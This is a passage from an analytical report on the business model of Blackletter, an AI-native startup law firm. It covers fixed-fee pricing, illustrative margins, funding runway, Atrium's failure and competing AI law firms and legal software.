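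Blackletter has good reasons not to cut corners, since its clients can leave and its lawyers are liable for negligence. But a client may not notice a missed clause for years, so the fear of losing clients is a weaker restraint than in most businesses. An hourly lawyer is tempted instead to keep reading after it has stopped being useful, though the client sees the result on the next bill.

### What AI has done to legal bills so far

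Large law firms have bought AI but still bill by the hour. According to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026), law firms put record sums into AI through 2025, with technology spending up 9.7%. Above the Law (2026), in an article on a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, calls predictions of the billable hour's demise "a genre unto itself". Such predictions return every few years, but firms have kept finding ways to charge more.

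Clio's surveys show more change in pricing. Its *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) covers the spread of flat fees, though most firms still billed by the hour that year, according to a summary by 2Civility, a website on professionalism for Illinois lawyers. Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* reports that by 2026, over half of the large firms and nearly half of the mid-sized ones in Clio's survey had changed their pricing, but 86% of lawyers practising alone and 78% of small firms had not. Clio warns them that if AI cuts a five-hour task to one hour, billing by the hour gives the client an 80% discount.

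A firm that changed its prices didn't necessarily cut them, since it may have raised its hourly rates. Clio's revenue figures suggest that firms are keeping a good part of the benefit from AI. In 2026, 64% of legal professionals at firms using AI said it had helped revenue, up from 36% a year earlier. Firms using Clio's own AI earned 8.1% more per lawyer than comparable firms without it. Clio has an obvious interest in that result, and firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy its AI. Still, these figures fit poorly with the simple version of the incentive argument, which predicts that hourly firms will lose money when they adopt AI.

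Fixed fees are more common in Britain and Ireland, where they cover 53% of matters and hourly billing covers 32%, according to Legal Futures' sponsored article *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*. The article links the shift to AI, but AI probably explains only part of the 53%, because lawyers there have long charged set prices for house purchases and wills.

Some large clients want a share of the savings. *In-house teams urged to lean on law firms* (Doraisamy, 2026) reports that HSBC's head of digital legal services wants companies' legal departments to lean on their outside firms to get value from AI as cost pressures grow. A global bank can do that because firms compete for its work. A startup with one contract to review has much less bargaining power, so a low advertised price may be more useful to it.

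All these surveys cover how firms bill or how much they earn. None compares what clients paid for a similar contract before and after AI, so it remains unclear whether AI has made legal work cheaper in general.

### What Blackletter charges

In its Visible Hands listing, Blackletter promises "no billable hours, no surprise invoices" and prices that are "often under half the cost of legacy firms". It may have a price list, because its 10% discount for Visible Hands members applies to "list pricing", but it doesn't appear to have published one, so outsiders can't check the cost claim. Visible Hands values the discount at up to $7,000, which would correspond to $70,000 of legal work and is the only public hint of how much Blackletter expects a client to spend.

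Whether a price is under half depends heavily on the firm a client would otherwise use. If a contract takes a conventional lawyer four hours, a fixed price of $1,300 compares as follows:

| Conventional lawyer's hourly rate | Conventional bill | $1,300 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $1,600 | 81% |
| $700 | $2,800 | 46% |
| $1,500 | $6,000 | 22% |

The AlleyWatch lawyer notes that some smaller firms charge hundreds of dollars an hour less than the largest ones. Blackletter's claim could easily be true for a startup leaving a large New York firm but not for one leaving a small practice, which is consistent with its use of the word "often."

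BetaKit describes the firm's pricing as "outcome-based, fixed-fee", but the two terms normally conflict. A lawyer with an outcome-based fee usually earns more if the client wins or the deal closes, as when an injury lawyer takes a share of the compensation. A fixed fee doesn't depend on the outcome. Blackletter quotes its price as soon as the request arrives, before anyone can know the result, and there is no public sign that it later adjusts the bill.

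Built In Chicago reports that the firm is aiming for legal work that is "outcome-focused rather than driven by billable hours". This probably means that clients pay for a finished piece of work. If the hotel group walked away from the negotiation, Larkspur would presumably still owe Blackletter for the redline. Other firms use similar language. Law Gazette's *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes*, a British feature, describes a move towards "outcomes as a service".

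It is less clear whether the price covers one review of the hotel group's contract or every round until both companies sign. Larkspur would pay $1,300 if it covers every round, but perhaps $3,900 for three rounds if each review is charged separately. Someone comparing Blackletter with General Legal, which advertises $500 "per deal", would need to know which applies.

### The margin on one contract

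Blackletter has not published its costs, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the firm charges $1,300 for a contract, and a lawyer costs it $290,000 a year in pay and overheads and does 1,500 hours of productive work. Each productive hour then costs the firm about $193.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's time | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Cost of that time | $773 | $290 |
| Computing | None | $20 |
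| Left from $1,300 | $527 (41%) | $990 (76%) |

If computing costs $20, the fee covers about 6.6 hours of the lawyer's time. If the work takes less time, the money left over still has to pay for the engineers who write the software, the sales staff, rent and insurance.

The cut from four hours to one and a half may be optimistic. The largest time saving in the trials with law students described earlier was 37%, which would leave about 61% of the fee. At General Legal's price of $500, an hour and a half of work would leave 38%, and about two and a half hours would use up the whole fee.

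The figure for the lawyer's cost may be too low. Blackletter is advertising for lawyers with four to ten years of experience. Torys' *Current Opportunities* lists New York salaries of $310,000 for a fourth-year lawyer and $435,000 for one in the eighth year or later, before benefits or overheads. Startups can pay less in cash by offering equity. Recruiting from Scratch's *Member of Legal Staff* lists a salary of $175,000 to $210,000 plus equity at an unnamed, venture-backed legal startup in New York, but the job is for a junior lawyer.

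The assumption of 1,500 productive hours may be too generous as well. At Clio's 3.4 billable hours a day, a lawyer who works 230 days a year bills only about 780 hours. Blackletter's lawyers might do better if other staff find the clients and send the bills, but they also have to write playbooks and help the engineers. The results change a great deal:

| Assumption | Cost per hour | Left after 4 hours | Left after 1.5 hours and $20 of computing |
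|---|---|---|---|
| $290,000 a year, 1,500 hours | $193 | 41% | 76% |
| $435,000 a year, 1,500 hours | $290 | 11% | 65% |
| $290,000 a year, 780 hours | $372 | A loss of 14% | 56% |

On the less favourable assumptions, a firm without AI would barely break even or would lose money if it charged $1,300. A firm that needed only an hour and a half would still make a good profit.

But the firm pays its lawyers a salary, so it saves money only if it fills the hours AI frees up. A lawyer who spends four hours on each contract can handle 375 a year, worth $487,500 in fees. At an hour and a half each, she could handle 1,000, worth $1.3 million. If only 375 contracts arrive, the firm collects the same $487,500, pays the same $290,000 and has a lawyer with little to do for most of the year. Hourly firms have the same problem, and Blackletter can solve it only by finding more clients or hiring fewer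 lawyers.

### When the other side is difficult

Suppose Larkspur has paid $1,300 for the whole negotiation with the hotel group, and the hotel group's lawyers then reject both liability limits that Larkspur's lawyer proposed. Each new draft costs another $20 in computing.

| Work | Total hours | Left from the $1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| First redline | 1.5 | $990 |
| Second redline, after the hotel group rejects the limits | 3 | $680 |
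| Two one-hour calls with its lawyers | 5 | $293 |
| Third redline | 6.5 | A loss of $17 |
| Final changes and check before signing | 8 | A loss of $327 |

A lawyer at $700 an hour would have charged Larkspur $5,600 for those eight hours. Larkspur avoided that bill because its price was fixed, but its law firm lost money.

AI helps least with negotiation calls. Software can prepare a lawyer to argue about data breaches, but she still has to spend an hour on the call, and the other side decides how many hours of calls there will be.

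The firm can afford some contracts like this one. If one in five contracts is this difficult, it keeps an average of 56% of its fees, and if half are, it keeps about 26%. But the chief executive of Onit, which sells software to legal departments, argues in *From the CEO's Desk* that what looks like the same legal task can take ten times as long in one matter as in another. Fifteen hours on a $1,300 contract would cost the firm about $1,600 more than it charged.

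A fixed price therefore works a little like insurance, with profits on easy contracts covering losses on hard ones. At the Stanford meeting where Kerbis spoke, one participant described a large law firm's idea of charging clients $100,000 a year to handle the legal work after any cyberattack. That work can cost $1 million, so the firm would make money if fewer than one client in ten needed it each year. Blackletter has only about 75 clients across whom to spread this kind of risk.

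Fixed prices could also attract the contracts that take the most work, just as insurance can attract the worst risks. A founder might check a simple contract with a general AI model and pay nobody, then send Blackletter the one with an aggressive customer on the other side. An immediate quote makes this harder to prevent, since nobody has had time to read the document closely. Software could estimate the price from the contract's length and type, and from how the other company behaved in earlier negotiations. Blackletter could also charge for each round of negotiation, but clients would then carry some of the risk again.

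### How long $6 million lasts

Blackletter lists 11 employees and raised the $6 million to hire more. If it grew to 20 employees who cost an average of $250,000 each a year, it would spend $5 million a year, and the $6 million would last about 14 months without revenue. The firm would have to start looking for more money well before then, because investors take months to decide and offer poor terms to a company that is about to run out of cash.

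If the 75 clients paid an average of $20,000 a year, the firm would collect $1.5 million and the $6 million seed round would last about 21 months. To cover $5 million in annual costs, each client would have to pay about $67,000 a year. That is close to the $70,000 of work implied by the maximum saving in the Visible Hands offer, so the average client would have to spend about as much as the heaviest user the offer seems designed for.

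At $1,300 each, it would take about 3,850 contracts to bring in $5 million a year, or roughly one a week from every client. A software company with an active sales team might need that many. A startup with five employees would not, unless it was also hiring or raising money. Larger jobs would help, since a single $30,000 financing brings in about as much money as 23 contracts.

If each contract took an hour and a half, four lawyers could handle all 3,850, and the fees from their work would also cover the cost of the other 16 people. At four hours each, the firm would need more than ten lawyers. The software therefore affects costs mainly by changing how many lawyers the firm has to hire, and computing would cost only about $77,000 a year.

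### Atrium

Atrium, a much better-funded company founded in San Francisco in 2017, tried a similar plan before language models could draft contracts. It combined a law firm for startups with a software company. Its chief executive, Justin Kan, had co-founded the video-streaming service Twitch and was not a lawyer. He thought of Atrium after spending more than $2 million on legal services at his own startups, much of it for financing documents. Rosenbluth says his idea, too, came from being a dissatisfied client.

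Kan raised $10 million in 2017 and another $65 million a year later, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (Strom, 2020, *Atrium Law’s Pivot Puts $75M Into Legal Disruption Perspective*). The technology company took the investors' money, and a separate, traditional law firm served the clients. Above the Law (2020) traces this arrangement to Clearspire, an earlier company that closed in 2012 after raising roughly $7 million.

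By September 2019, Atrium had more than 400 clients and about 170 employees, including 30 lawyers. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Twitch Co-Founder’s New Startup Rents Lawyers to Other Startups* (2019) lists its prices. A basic membership cost $500 a month and included an hour of general advice. For $1,500 a month, clients got a second hour of advice, plus routine work on hiring, contracts and board meetings. Larger projects had flat fees, starting at $30,000 for a Series A (usually a startup's first large venture round). If a deal took longer than planned, Atrium paid for the extra work.

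Atrium had not made a profit. Its employees would have cost $25.5 million a year, or about $64,000 per client, even at $150,000 each, which is a low guess for San Francisco. A client with the more expensive membership paid $18,000 a year for it. To make up the difference, that client would have had to buy about one and a half Series A financings every year, but a company raises a Series A only once.

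The software did not save enough time to close that gap. Kan said it cut an average of five hours from the paperwork for a financing. At $700 an hour, that is $3,500, or about 12% of the $30,000 fee.

In January 2020, Atrium laid off most of its lawyers. Its press team told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that it would build a network of professional services for founders, but by March Kan had given up on that plan (Artificial Lawyer, *Atrium Kills Re-Birth Plan, Hands Back $$$*, 2020). He laid off about 100 remaining employees (LawNext, 2020) and returned some of the money to investors.

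Explanations for Atrium's closure differ. TechCrunch, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Legal software specialist Atrium lays off all 100 employees* (2020), reported that Atrium had failed to become more efficient than a traditional law firm. Michel Narganes, a partner in the law firm, said the investors had concluded that "the tech side wasn't making sense" as a business. She and another partner kept the law firm going with about five staff and most of its core clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atrium Law to Continue as Small Firm After Tech Business Closes* (2020).

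Kan mostly blamed the services side of the business. "Don't build a services company," he wrote a year later, because managing everyone is more work and "the reward isn't there". In comments collected in Global Legal Post's *'Don't build a services company'*, he also said Atrium had hired too many people, had not developed anything different enough before launching and had been too slow to change its business model. He wished it had moved sooner to "a flat rate hourly model". He didn't explain the phrase, but it sounds like a single hourly price, which would have made clients pay for overruns again.

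Hans Kim, who became a partner at Atrium in 2018, told Strom that building a law firm and a software company together had been "incredibly challenging", partly because lawyers and engineers have trouble understanding each other. Liam Brown, whose company Elevate also combined legal services with software, described trying to build software to support a law firm as "an opportunity to burn through a lot of cash".

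The technology has changed most since then. Atrium's software handled routine steps such as preparing financing documents for signature. A language model can read the other side's contract, compare it with a playbook and draft the changes, which is much closer to what the lawyers spend their time on. Blackletter can also pay for an existing model by usage instead of building everything itself. If its lawyers really save more than half their time, it has solved the problem TechCrunch's report identified.

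Blackletter is also much smaller than Atrium was, and its American lawyers work remotely. Kan recommended both a leaner team and remote work. A small staff gives the firm time to change its prices before its costs force it to, but with $6 million it can afford far fewer mistakes than Atrium could with $75 million.

Investors have returned to the idea. Norm Law, which combines AI with lawyers' oversight, has backing from Bain Capital, Blackstone and Vanguard, and in January 2026 it recruited a former leader of the large firm Sidley Austin as chairman, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026). Atrium also had famous investors, so such backing is evidence of enthusiasm more than of profits.

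Even with better software, Blackletter still has to manage lawyers and engineers together, absorb the cost of difficult negotiations and find enough work to fill the time it saves. Runyon lists demand among the deeper challenges facing AI-native firms. Atrium's competitors had no comparable software, but now any law firm can buy a language model, and so can the startups that would otherwise hire a law firm.

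## Winning clients from other law firms and from AI software

Blackletter competes with both AI software and other law firms. A startup with a contract to review can paste it into a general AI model, buy contract software, hire another new law firm built around AI, or ask an established firm for its startup rates. A startup that needs legal work to raise money has much the same options.

Larkspur, the imaginary startup that received a hotel group's 30-page contract, might compare them like this:

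| Option | Price | Speed | Who answers for a mistake | If the hotel group refuses the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI model | A small monthly subscription | Minutes | Larkspur | Larkspur negotiates alone |
| Contract software | A larger subscription | Minutes, plus checking | Mostly Larkspur | Larkspur's manager or in-house lawyer takes over |
| New firm built around AI | $500 to $1,300 | Hours to a day | The lawyer and the firm | A lawyer negotiates, perhaps for another fee |
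| Established firm | $2,800 by the hour, or a fixed startup fee | Days | The lawyer and the firm | Specialists can join, and the bill may grow |

The $500 is General Legal's advertised price, and the other figures are guesses or illustrations.

The right choice depends on how much a mistake could cost. If there is a 2% chance that a bad clause in the hotel contract will cost Larkspur $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000. A lawyer who halves that risk is worth $5,000, so $1,300 is a good price. For a standard confidentiality agreement, there might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000, which is an expected loss of $50. Paying a lawyer even $500 makes little sense in that case, and a general model is probably good enough.

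In a financing, the sums are larger and the investors have their own lawyers. Carta's *Startup Fundraising Closing Costs Are Out of Control* estimates that founders pay $40,000 to $120,000, including administrative costs, to close a seed or Series A round. The estimate may be high, because Carta, which keeps companies' ownership records, wrote this to sell a flat-fee service.

Hiring a cheaper lawyer reduces only part of that bill, because the startup often agrees to pay the lead investor's legal fees too. If Larkspur's lawyers charge $40,000 and the investor's charge $20,000, halving the fee for Larkspur's lawyers would cut the total by a third.

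Many of the smallest funding rounds need little legal work. SAFEs accounted for 93% of pre-seed rounds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *Startup lawyers*, a guide for founders. The better-paid work is in priced rounds, where founders tend to be more cautious about whom they hire.

### Other new firms built around AI

Blackletter's $6 million is small beside what several similar businesses have raised:

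| Firm | Money raised | Clients or revenue | Main work | Pricing | Owners or backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Law | Over $260 million, through Norm Ai | Norm Ai's clients manage over $30 trillion | Deals and compliance for financial institutions | Outcome-based | Affiliated with Norm Ai, which has outside investors |
| Crosby | About $85 million | Almost 30,000 deals handled | Commercial contracts | Per project | Venture funds and the law firm Cooley |
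| Alecto | $20 million | $8 million in annualized revenue | Home sales in the UK | "Mass-market" | Venture funds and the law firm Mishcon de Reya |
| Carta Law | Has Carta's resources | Large private equity firms | Fund paperwork and seed rounds | Per job or flat fee | Carta |
| Moritz | $9 million | Over 100 companies | Business contracts | Fixed fee | Y Combinator and the fund 20VC |
| Blackletter | $6 million | About 75 clients, by its own count | General startup work | Fixed fee | Venture funds, through an undisclosed structure |

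Crosby is the most useful comparison because it started with almost the same amount as Blackletter. It raised $5.8 million in June 2025 and $20 million that October, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Hybrid AI Law Firm, Crosby, Raises $20m* (2025). Its first 1,000 contracts took 173 days, and by October it was working about eight times as fast. Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding* describes the next round as its third in less than a year.

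$6 million is a normal amount to start with, but Blackletter started more than a year after Crosby. Investors considering its next round can compare its growth with Crosby's.

Blackletter offers more kinds of work than Crosby. A startup that uses Crosby for sales contracts still needs someone to issue stock options and write employment agreements, and it may prefer one firm that knows the whole company. Rosenbluth also told Riehl that Blackletter is building on both sides of the Canada-US border. That suits a Toronto startup with Canadian employees and American customers, though Torys could serve such a startup too.

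Alecto has grown fastest, but in a very different market and by adding a lot of people. It went from three people in January 2026 to 85 in November, according to *AI law firm Alecto raises $20m as it targets UK conveyancing* (Young, 2026). Its $8 million in annualized revenue is about $94,000 per person, which isn't much if many of them are experienced lawyers. Alecto may have hired ahead of demand, though, and it reached the $8 million within its first eight months of trading, perhaps with fewer than 85 people.

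Alecto's founder, Will Rice, previously built a mortgage lender, and the company wants mortgage brokers and estate agents to send it customers. One good relationship with a broker could bring in hundreds of home buyers. Blackletter's closest equivalent to these brokers and agents is its investors.

Norm Law has benefited from such investors. Blackstone and Bain Capital Ventures backed its affiliated software company, Norm Ai, and are also clients of the law firm. In the funding announcement by Norm Ai (2026), a Bain partner says that the way Norm Law represents Bain in deals also benefits the companies Bain has invested in. Lerer Hippeau could introduce Blackletter to the more than 350 companies it has backed. If one in ten hired Blackletter, the firm would gain about 35 clients, nearly half as many as it has now.

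Carta's guide calls recommendations from founders and investors the "highest-signal" way to find a lawyer, and a partner at Gunderson Dettmer, a large startup law firm, says he gets most of his clients through referrals. But the guide also warns founders to check that a lawyer recommended by an investor is loyal to the company. Blackletter would have to reassure clients of its loyalty whenever one of its own investors referred them.

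Norm Law works for large financial institutions, so it competes little with Blackletter for clients. It may compete more for lawyers. Norm Ai's $120 million round in July 2026 will help pay for more senior attorneys and engineers, and Blackletter wants to hire both.

Moritz is the closest rival in size and services. Doolpa's *Moritz, AI-Native Law Firm From Ex-OpenAI Counsel, Raises $9M* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that Moritz will use the money to expand its "contracted" bench of senior lawyers. If these are freelancers, Moritz pays them little or nothing in a quiet week, whereas Blackletter must still pay its lawyers' salaries. But a freelancer may be busy when a client's second contract arrives, and another lawyer would then have to learn the client's business.

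A firm can also attract startups after raising much less money. Soxton, a New York firm founded by the former Cooley lawyer Logan Brown, had raised only $2.5 million when it said it had helped more than 270 businesses, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod Soxton Raises $2.5m For Startup Legal Needs* (2025). It claimed to save customers an average of $45,000 in legal fees in their first month. Few new startups would have spent that much in a month, so the figure is probably based on a large firm's prices for work that many of them would have put off or done themselves.

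A founder comparing Blackletter, Moritz and Soxton would find that all three combine lawyers with AI and charge less than a conventional firm. The founder can't easily compare the quality of their work, and so may choose the lawyer they like best on the first call, or the firm a friend has used.

### Carta and the seed round

Many startups already use Carta's software to record who owns their shares, which makes it a more serious competitor for financings than its legal business alone would. In May 2026 it bought Avantia, a law firm that uses AI to do routine work for investment funds, and renamed it Carta Law. It has since added a service that, according to Carta, handles the legal work for a seed round from start to finish for a flat fee. The company promises 24-hour turnaround on key documents, as Blackletter does for everyday matters.

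Carta can advertise to founders just as they are about to hire a lawyer. Its guide to choosing a startup lawyer includes several pitches for Carta Law. After a funding round closes, Carta can add the new shares to the ownership records it already keeps. Blackletter has to find the same founders through investors, referrals and discounts.

In *Introducing Carta Law (fka Avantia Law)*, Carta's chief executive explains the purchase (Ward, 2026). He believes funds overpay top law firms for plentiful, fairly simple legal work, and he expects the smartest firms to let Carta take it so that they can concentrate on strategy and negotiation. That would hurt Blackletter if it depends on this routine work, because Carta could afford to charge very little for it to attract customers to its software.

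But Carta Law can have a conflict of interest when a startup negotiates with a fund. Avantia built its business by serving funds, and Carta sells them software too. If the fund investing in Larkspur is a Carta Law client, the firm may need consent from both sides to represent Larkspur, and Larkspur might reasonably prefer a lawyer with no such connection. Carta warns in its own guide that some firms represent both founders and investors, whose interests "do not always align". Blackletter has a similar problem with its venture backers, though there are far fewer of them than there are funds using Carta.

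### Established firms that court startups

Cooley may be the hardest established firm for Blackletter to beat. It worked with the legal-software company Legora to build GO Lab, a service for startups in the Y Combinator accelerator. It has also invested in Crosby and has worked for Blackletter's lead investor. A founder who hires Cooley gets a firm that the next investor probably already knows.

Other established firms have hedged in the same way. Fenwick, another firm known for startup work, invested in Norm Ai, and Mishcon de Reya invested in Alecto. If clients move to the new firms, the investing firms will still get a share of the profit. An established firm that owns part of a competitor also has some reason to send it small jobs.

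In Canada, Blackletter competes with two large firms that have their own startup programs. McCarthy Tétrault runs MT Forge, and BLG runs Beyond CoFound for companies from pre-seed to Series B and later. BLG offers fixed-fee services or a "fractional" general counsel, a lawyer who acts as a startup's head of legal for part of the week. That lawyer could read the hotel group's contract and also advise Larkspur to stop selling to hotels until it has better data security. A firm that charges by the document has fewer chances to give such advice unless the client asks.

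BLG also promotes its startup work alongside much larger deals, such as the American lender Affirm's $340 million acquisition of PayBright, a Canadian payments company. Founders who hope to sell their company one day may see that as a reason to start with a firm that can handle the sale.

Established firms can charge startups less than the work costs because some of those startups may later bring them such deals. If a program lost $10,000 on each of 20 startups, it would lose $200,000 in total. A $500,000 fee for handling the sale of just one of them would more than cover that loss. The sale may be seven years away, though. A large firm can wait, but Blackletter might run out of money first, and it has not shown publicly that a client would trust it with the sale.

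Established firms can also wait to be paid. According to Carta's guide, some let a startup defer its fees until it has raised money or reached a certain revenue. If Blackletter let each of its 75 clients defer $25,000, it would be owed almost $1.9 million, nearly a third of its seed round, and some of those startups would fail and never pay.

Capacity is harder for a small firm to copy. Suppose a buyer wants to acquire Larkspur and sign in three weeks, and the sale takes 600 hours of legal work. Five lawyers would each have to work on it full time, at 40 hours a week. Blackletter may have no other lawyers, in which case its other clients would stop getting their contracts back in 24 hours. Larkspur would also need advice on tax, privacy and intellectual property, and a small firm is unlikely to have a specialist in each. Blackletter could hire outside specialists or bring in a larger firm,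 but the larger firm might then keep the client.

Established firms have weaknesses too. A small client may get a junior lawyer and wait behind larger ones. Carta's guide suggests founders ask whether a partner or a junior associate will do the work, and Blackletter can answer that an experienced lawyer leads every job. Many startup packages also cover only specific tasks, so the client may still pay by the hour for an unexpected problem.

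Low prices may persuade founders less than Blackletter hopes. Sara Mauskopf, chief executive of the childcare company Winnie, says in Carta's guide that legal fees won't "make or break" a startup and advises founders to look for a partner who can help the business grow. Most founders hire a lawyer only a few times, and a founder worried about a first priced round may pay another $20,000 for a firm that investors recognize.

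The largest firms are also spending heavily on AI. Kirkland & Ellis has committed $500 million to its own platform, and A&O Shearman plans to spend $1.1 billion over five years, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle The Warm Body of Weil Gotshal* (2026). A&O Shearman's plan averages $220 million a year, about 37 times Blackletter's round. Spending on this scale weakens the argument that partnerships can't pay for technology, at least for the largest firms. Most of the money will probably go towards work for very large companies, so startups may not notice any benefit for years.

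### Software for companies and their own lawyers

Harvey and Legora sell AI software that helps lawyers research, review and draft. Harvey raised $550 million in September 2026, and Legora raised the same amount in October. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, calculates that Harvey has raised over $1.5 billion, about 250 times as much as Blackletter. Legal technology companies raised more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly in a few large rounds, according to Law360's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research*. Harvey's September round was about half of that total.

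Harvey has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 3,000 customers, an average of about $133,000 per customer a year. Large law firms and companies presumably raise that average, but Harvey's software is still not meant for a ten-person startup without a lawyer. Harvey becomes a threat to Blackletter later, when a client grows enough to hire its own lawyer.

If an in-house lawyer costs $290,000 a year, the same money would buy about 223 contract reviews from Blackletter at $1,300 each. A client that sends more than four contracts a week would save money by hiring her, provided that she and her software could handle them all. She could also attend meetings and learn the business. Blackletter's busiest clients, whose work it needs to cover its costs, therefore have the most reason to leave.

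A company that hires its own lawyer may still send overflow work and financings to an outside firm. Blackletter could also charge frequent clients less. If a lawyer needs an hour and a half for each contract, the firm could halve its price to $650 and still have about $340 left after paying for her time and $20 of computing. At that price, hiring a lawyer would be cheaper only for a client with more than about 446 contracts a year.

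Software for smaller companies is a more immediate threat. GitLaw started with a free library of templates and has added an AI agent that lets startups draft, redline and review confidentiality agreements, software contracts and investor terms, according to Tech.eu's *GitLaw launches AI and closes $3M pre-seed led by Jackson Square Ventures* (2025). Blackletter advertises the same documents. In Toronto, Spellbook launched a new contract tool in June 2026, and its chief executive called it "bigger" than the launch of its first product (McLauchlan, *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world’s contracts with AI*, 2026).

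Two general AI companies, Anthropic and Microsoft, also launched legal products in 2026. Microsoft has an advantage because lawyers already exchange redlines in Word. A founder might never look for a legal startup if a program the company already pays for can review its contracts.

These products still leave the founder to decide which suggestions to accept. RedlineBench showed that models tend to accept changes they should reject. A lawyer might notice when the software accepts a harmful change, but a founder reading their first enterprise contract probably wouldn't. A founder's conversation with a chatbot may also lack the legal protection that normally keeps a lawyer's advice out of court.

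A founder who uses the software also bears most of the liability. LawSites (2026), a legal technology blog, notes that by offering legal services through an affiliated firm, Norm Ai became answerable for the quality of the work in a way that a software seller is not. For Larkspur, this is a good reason to pay a lawyer for the hotel contract, even if the software's redline looks just as good.

Software also takes effort to use well. In Wilbur (2026), *Building Legora’s Canadian legal AI presence from the ground up*, Daniel Himmel, who helped establish Legora in Canada, argues that sellers differ mainly in the support they give customers after signing up. If lawyers need that much help, a busy founder may prefer to send a Slack message to a law firm. Himmel is promoting his own company's support, though, and customers may need less of it as the tools improve.

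### Does BlackletterOS give a lasting advantage?

Every competitor can buy access to a general model, so Blackletter's own software is worth its cost only if it adds something. Suppose a lawyer with a general model needs two and a half hours for a contract and a Blackletter lawyer needs one and a half. At a cost of $193 an hour, the better software saves the firm $193. Now suppose that general models improve and the times fall to 75 minutes and 60 minutes:

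| | Competitor's time | Blackletter's time | Advantage per contract | Advantage on 3,850 contracts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | $193 | About $743,000 |
| With better models | 1.25 hours | 1 hour | $48 | About $186,000 |

In the first case, the software saves enough to pay for nearly three engineers at $250,000 each. In the second, it saves too little to pay for even one, so the firm would do better to buy a competitor's product and dismiss its engineers, even though its own software has also become faster.

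The gap might not shrink like this, because BlackletterOS already holds each client's past matters, while a competitor with a general model would have to collect them. Carta argues that general tools often fail to save time because lawyers have to set them up, check them and explain the results. It proposes building AI around the firm's own data instead. Carta sells legal services that work this way, but its argument seems right for a client with many past deals. If Larkspur's lawyer has to spend 20 minutes finding the company's last three hotel contracts, much of the benefit of a faster model disappears.

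That advantage is weaker when a client wants to leave. A client can generally get its file from its old lawyers, and Larkspur would have copies of its signed contracts. A new firm could use a model to read all 40 and draft a playbook. Today a lawyer might need a day to correct the result, but better models would reduce that time. The original lawyer's reasons for each concession would be harder to reconstruct, so a careful record of them could be the most valuable thing in BlackletterOS.

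Lessons from many clients might give a firm a longer-lasting advantage. Bain Capital Ventures' *Crosby is Redefining Legal Work with AI-Powered Contract Automation* compares contract clauses to code and argues that Crosby gains a "network effect" from its growing collection of them. Bain Capital Ventures has invested in Crosby, so it has a reason to believe in the effect. A firm that has negotiated with the same hotel group ten times might know which limits the group usually accepts, which a general model can't learn from public documents. But confidentiality restricts how a firm can use one client's negotiations to help another.

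If the effect is real, it favours Crosby, which has handled far more contracts than Blackletter. Blackletter could still learn more about work that Crosby doesn't do, such as Canadian employment contracts.

After Weil, Gotshal & Manges collapsed, Crosby bid an undisclosed amount for the firm's name and some of its internal data. Two other AI law firms are also interested in parts of what is left, and one of them, Vetta, wants its precedents and negotiating playbooks. This suggests that firms that already have good AI models think legal records are worth paying for. A competitor with enough cash may also be able to buy decades of experience at once, though LawFuel cautions that confidentiality and client contracts could severely limit what anyone can take.

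Crosby doesn't seem to think that general models will be enough. According to TBPN Digest's *Crosby raises $60M Series B and crosses $1B in client contracts* (2026), it relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March 2026 but planned to move to its own fine-tuned ones within about 18 months. Switching would make Crosby less dependent on suppliers that may also compete with it. The move is risky because a new general model could overtake a specialized one soon after Crosby has paid for it. Blackletter's founders know a lot about language models from their time at Cohere, but $6 million would not pay for many failed attempts at fine-tuning.

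Other firms can now rent much of what Blackletter is building. Manifest OS supplies technology to new law firms that charge fixed or outcome-based fees, and it raised $60 million at a $750 million valuation, according to Legal IT Insider's *Manifest OS raises $60m Series A to build AI-native law firm model*. An experienced lawyer could presumably use Manifest OS's software to start a similar firm without engineers. Talairis, the two-lawyer firm, built its own AI agents, so developing the software may not require a large team either.

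Client memory is also becoming a standard product. In October 2026, Harvey bought Aida, whose engineers will help it build tools that organize a law firm's internal knowledge for AI, according to The Fashion Law's tracker. Newcode sells law firms a system for building their own AI tools. An established firm could use either product on decades of contracts, while Blackletter's records go back only a few months.

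Blackletter can charge for its lawyers' judgment whatever happens to its software. Ryan Daniels told Upstarts that Crosby could stop developing its product and still make money as a better boutique law firm. Software companies don't have that fallback, so having accountable lawyers helps Blackletter compete with GitLaw or Microsoft. It doesn't distinguish Blackletter from Cooley or Moritz, because every competing law firm has accountable lawyers too.

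Better general models could help Blackletter as a law firm while making its software less distinctive. If a contract took one hour of a lawyer's time and $20 of computing, the firm could match General Legal's $500 price and have about $287 left after paying for both. It would need many more contracts to cover its other costs, but lower prices might attract startups that now use no lawyer.

The same models would let clients do more of the easy work themselves, and Blackletter's clients include AI companies that are better equipped for this than most. If the firm receives 100 contracts, of which 80 take an hour each and 20 take eight hours each, the average contract takes 2.4 hours and costs $464. If clients stop sending half of the easy ones, the average for the remaining 60 rises to 3.3 hours and $644. Blackletter would then have fewer contracts and a higher average cost per contract, even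 if its software hadn't become worse.
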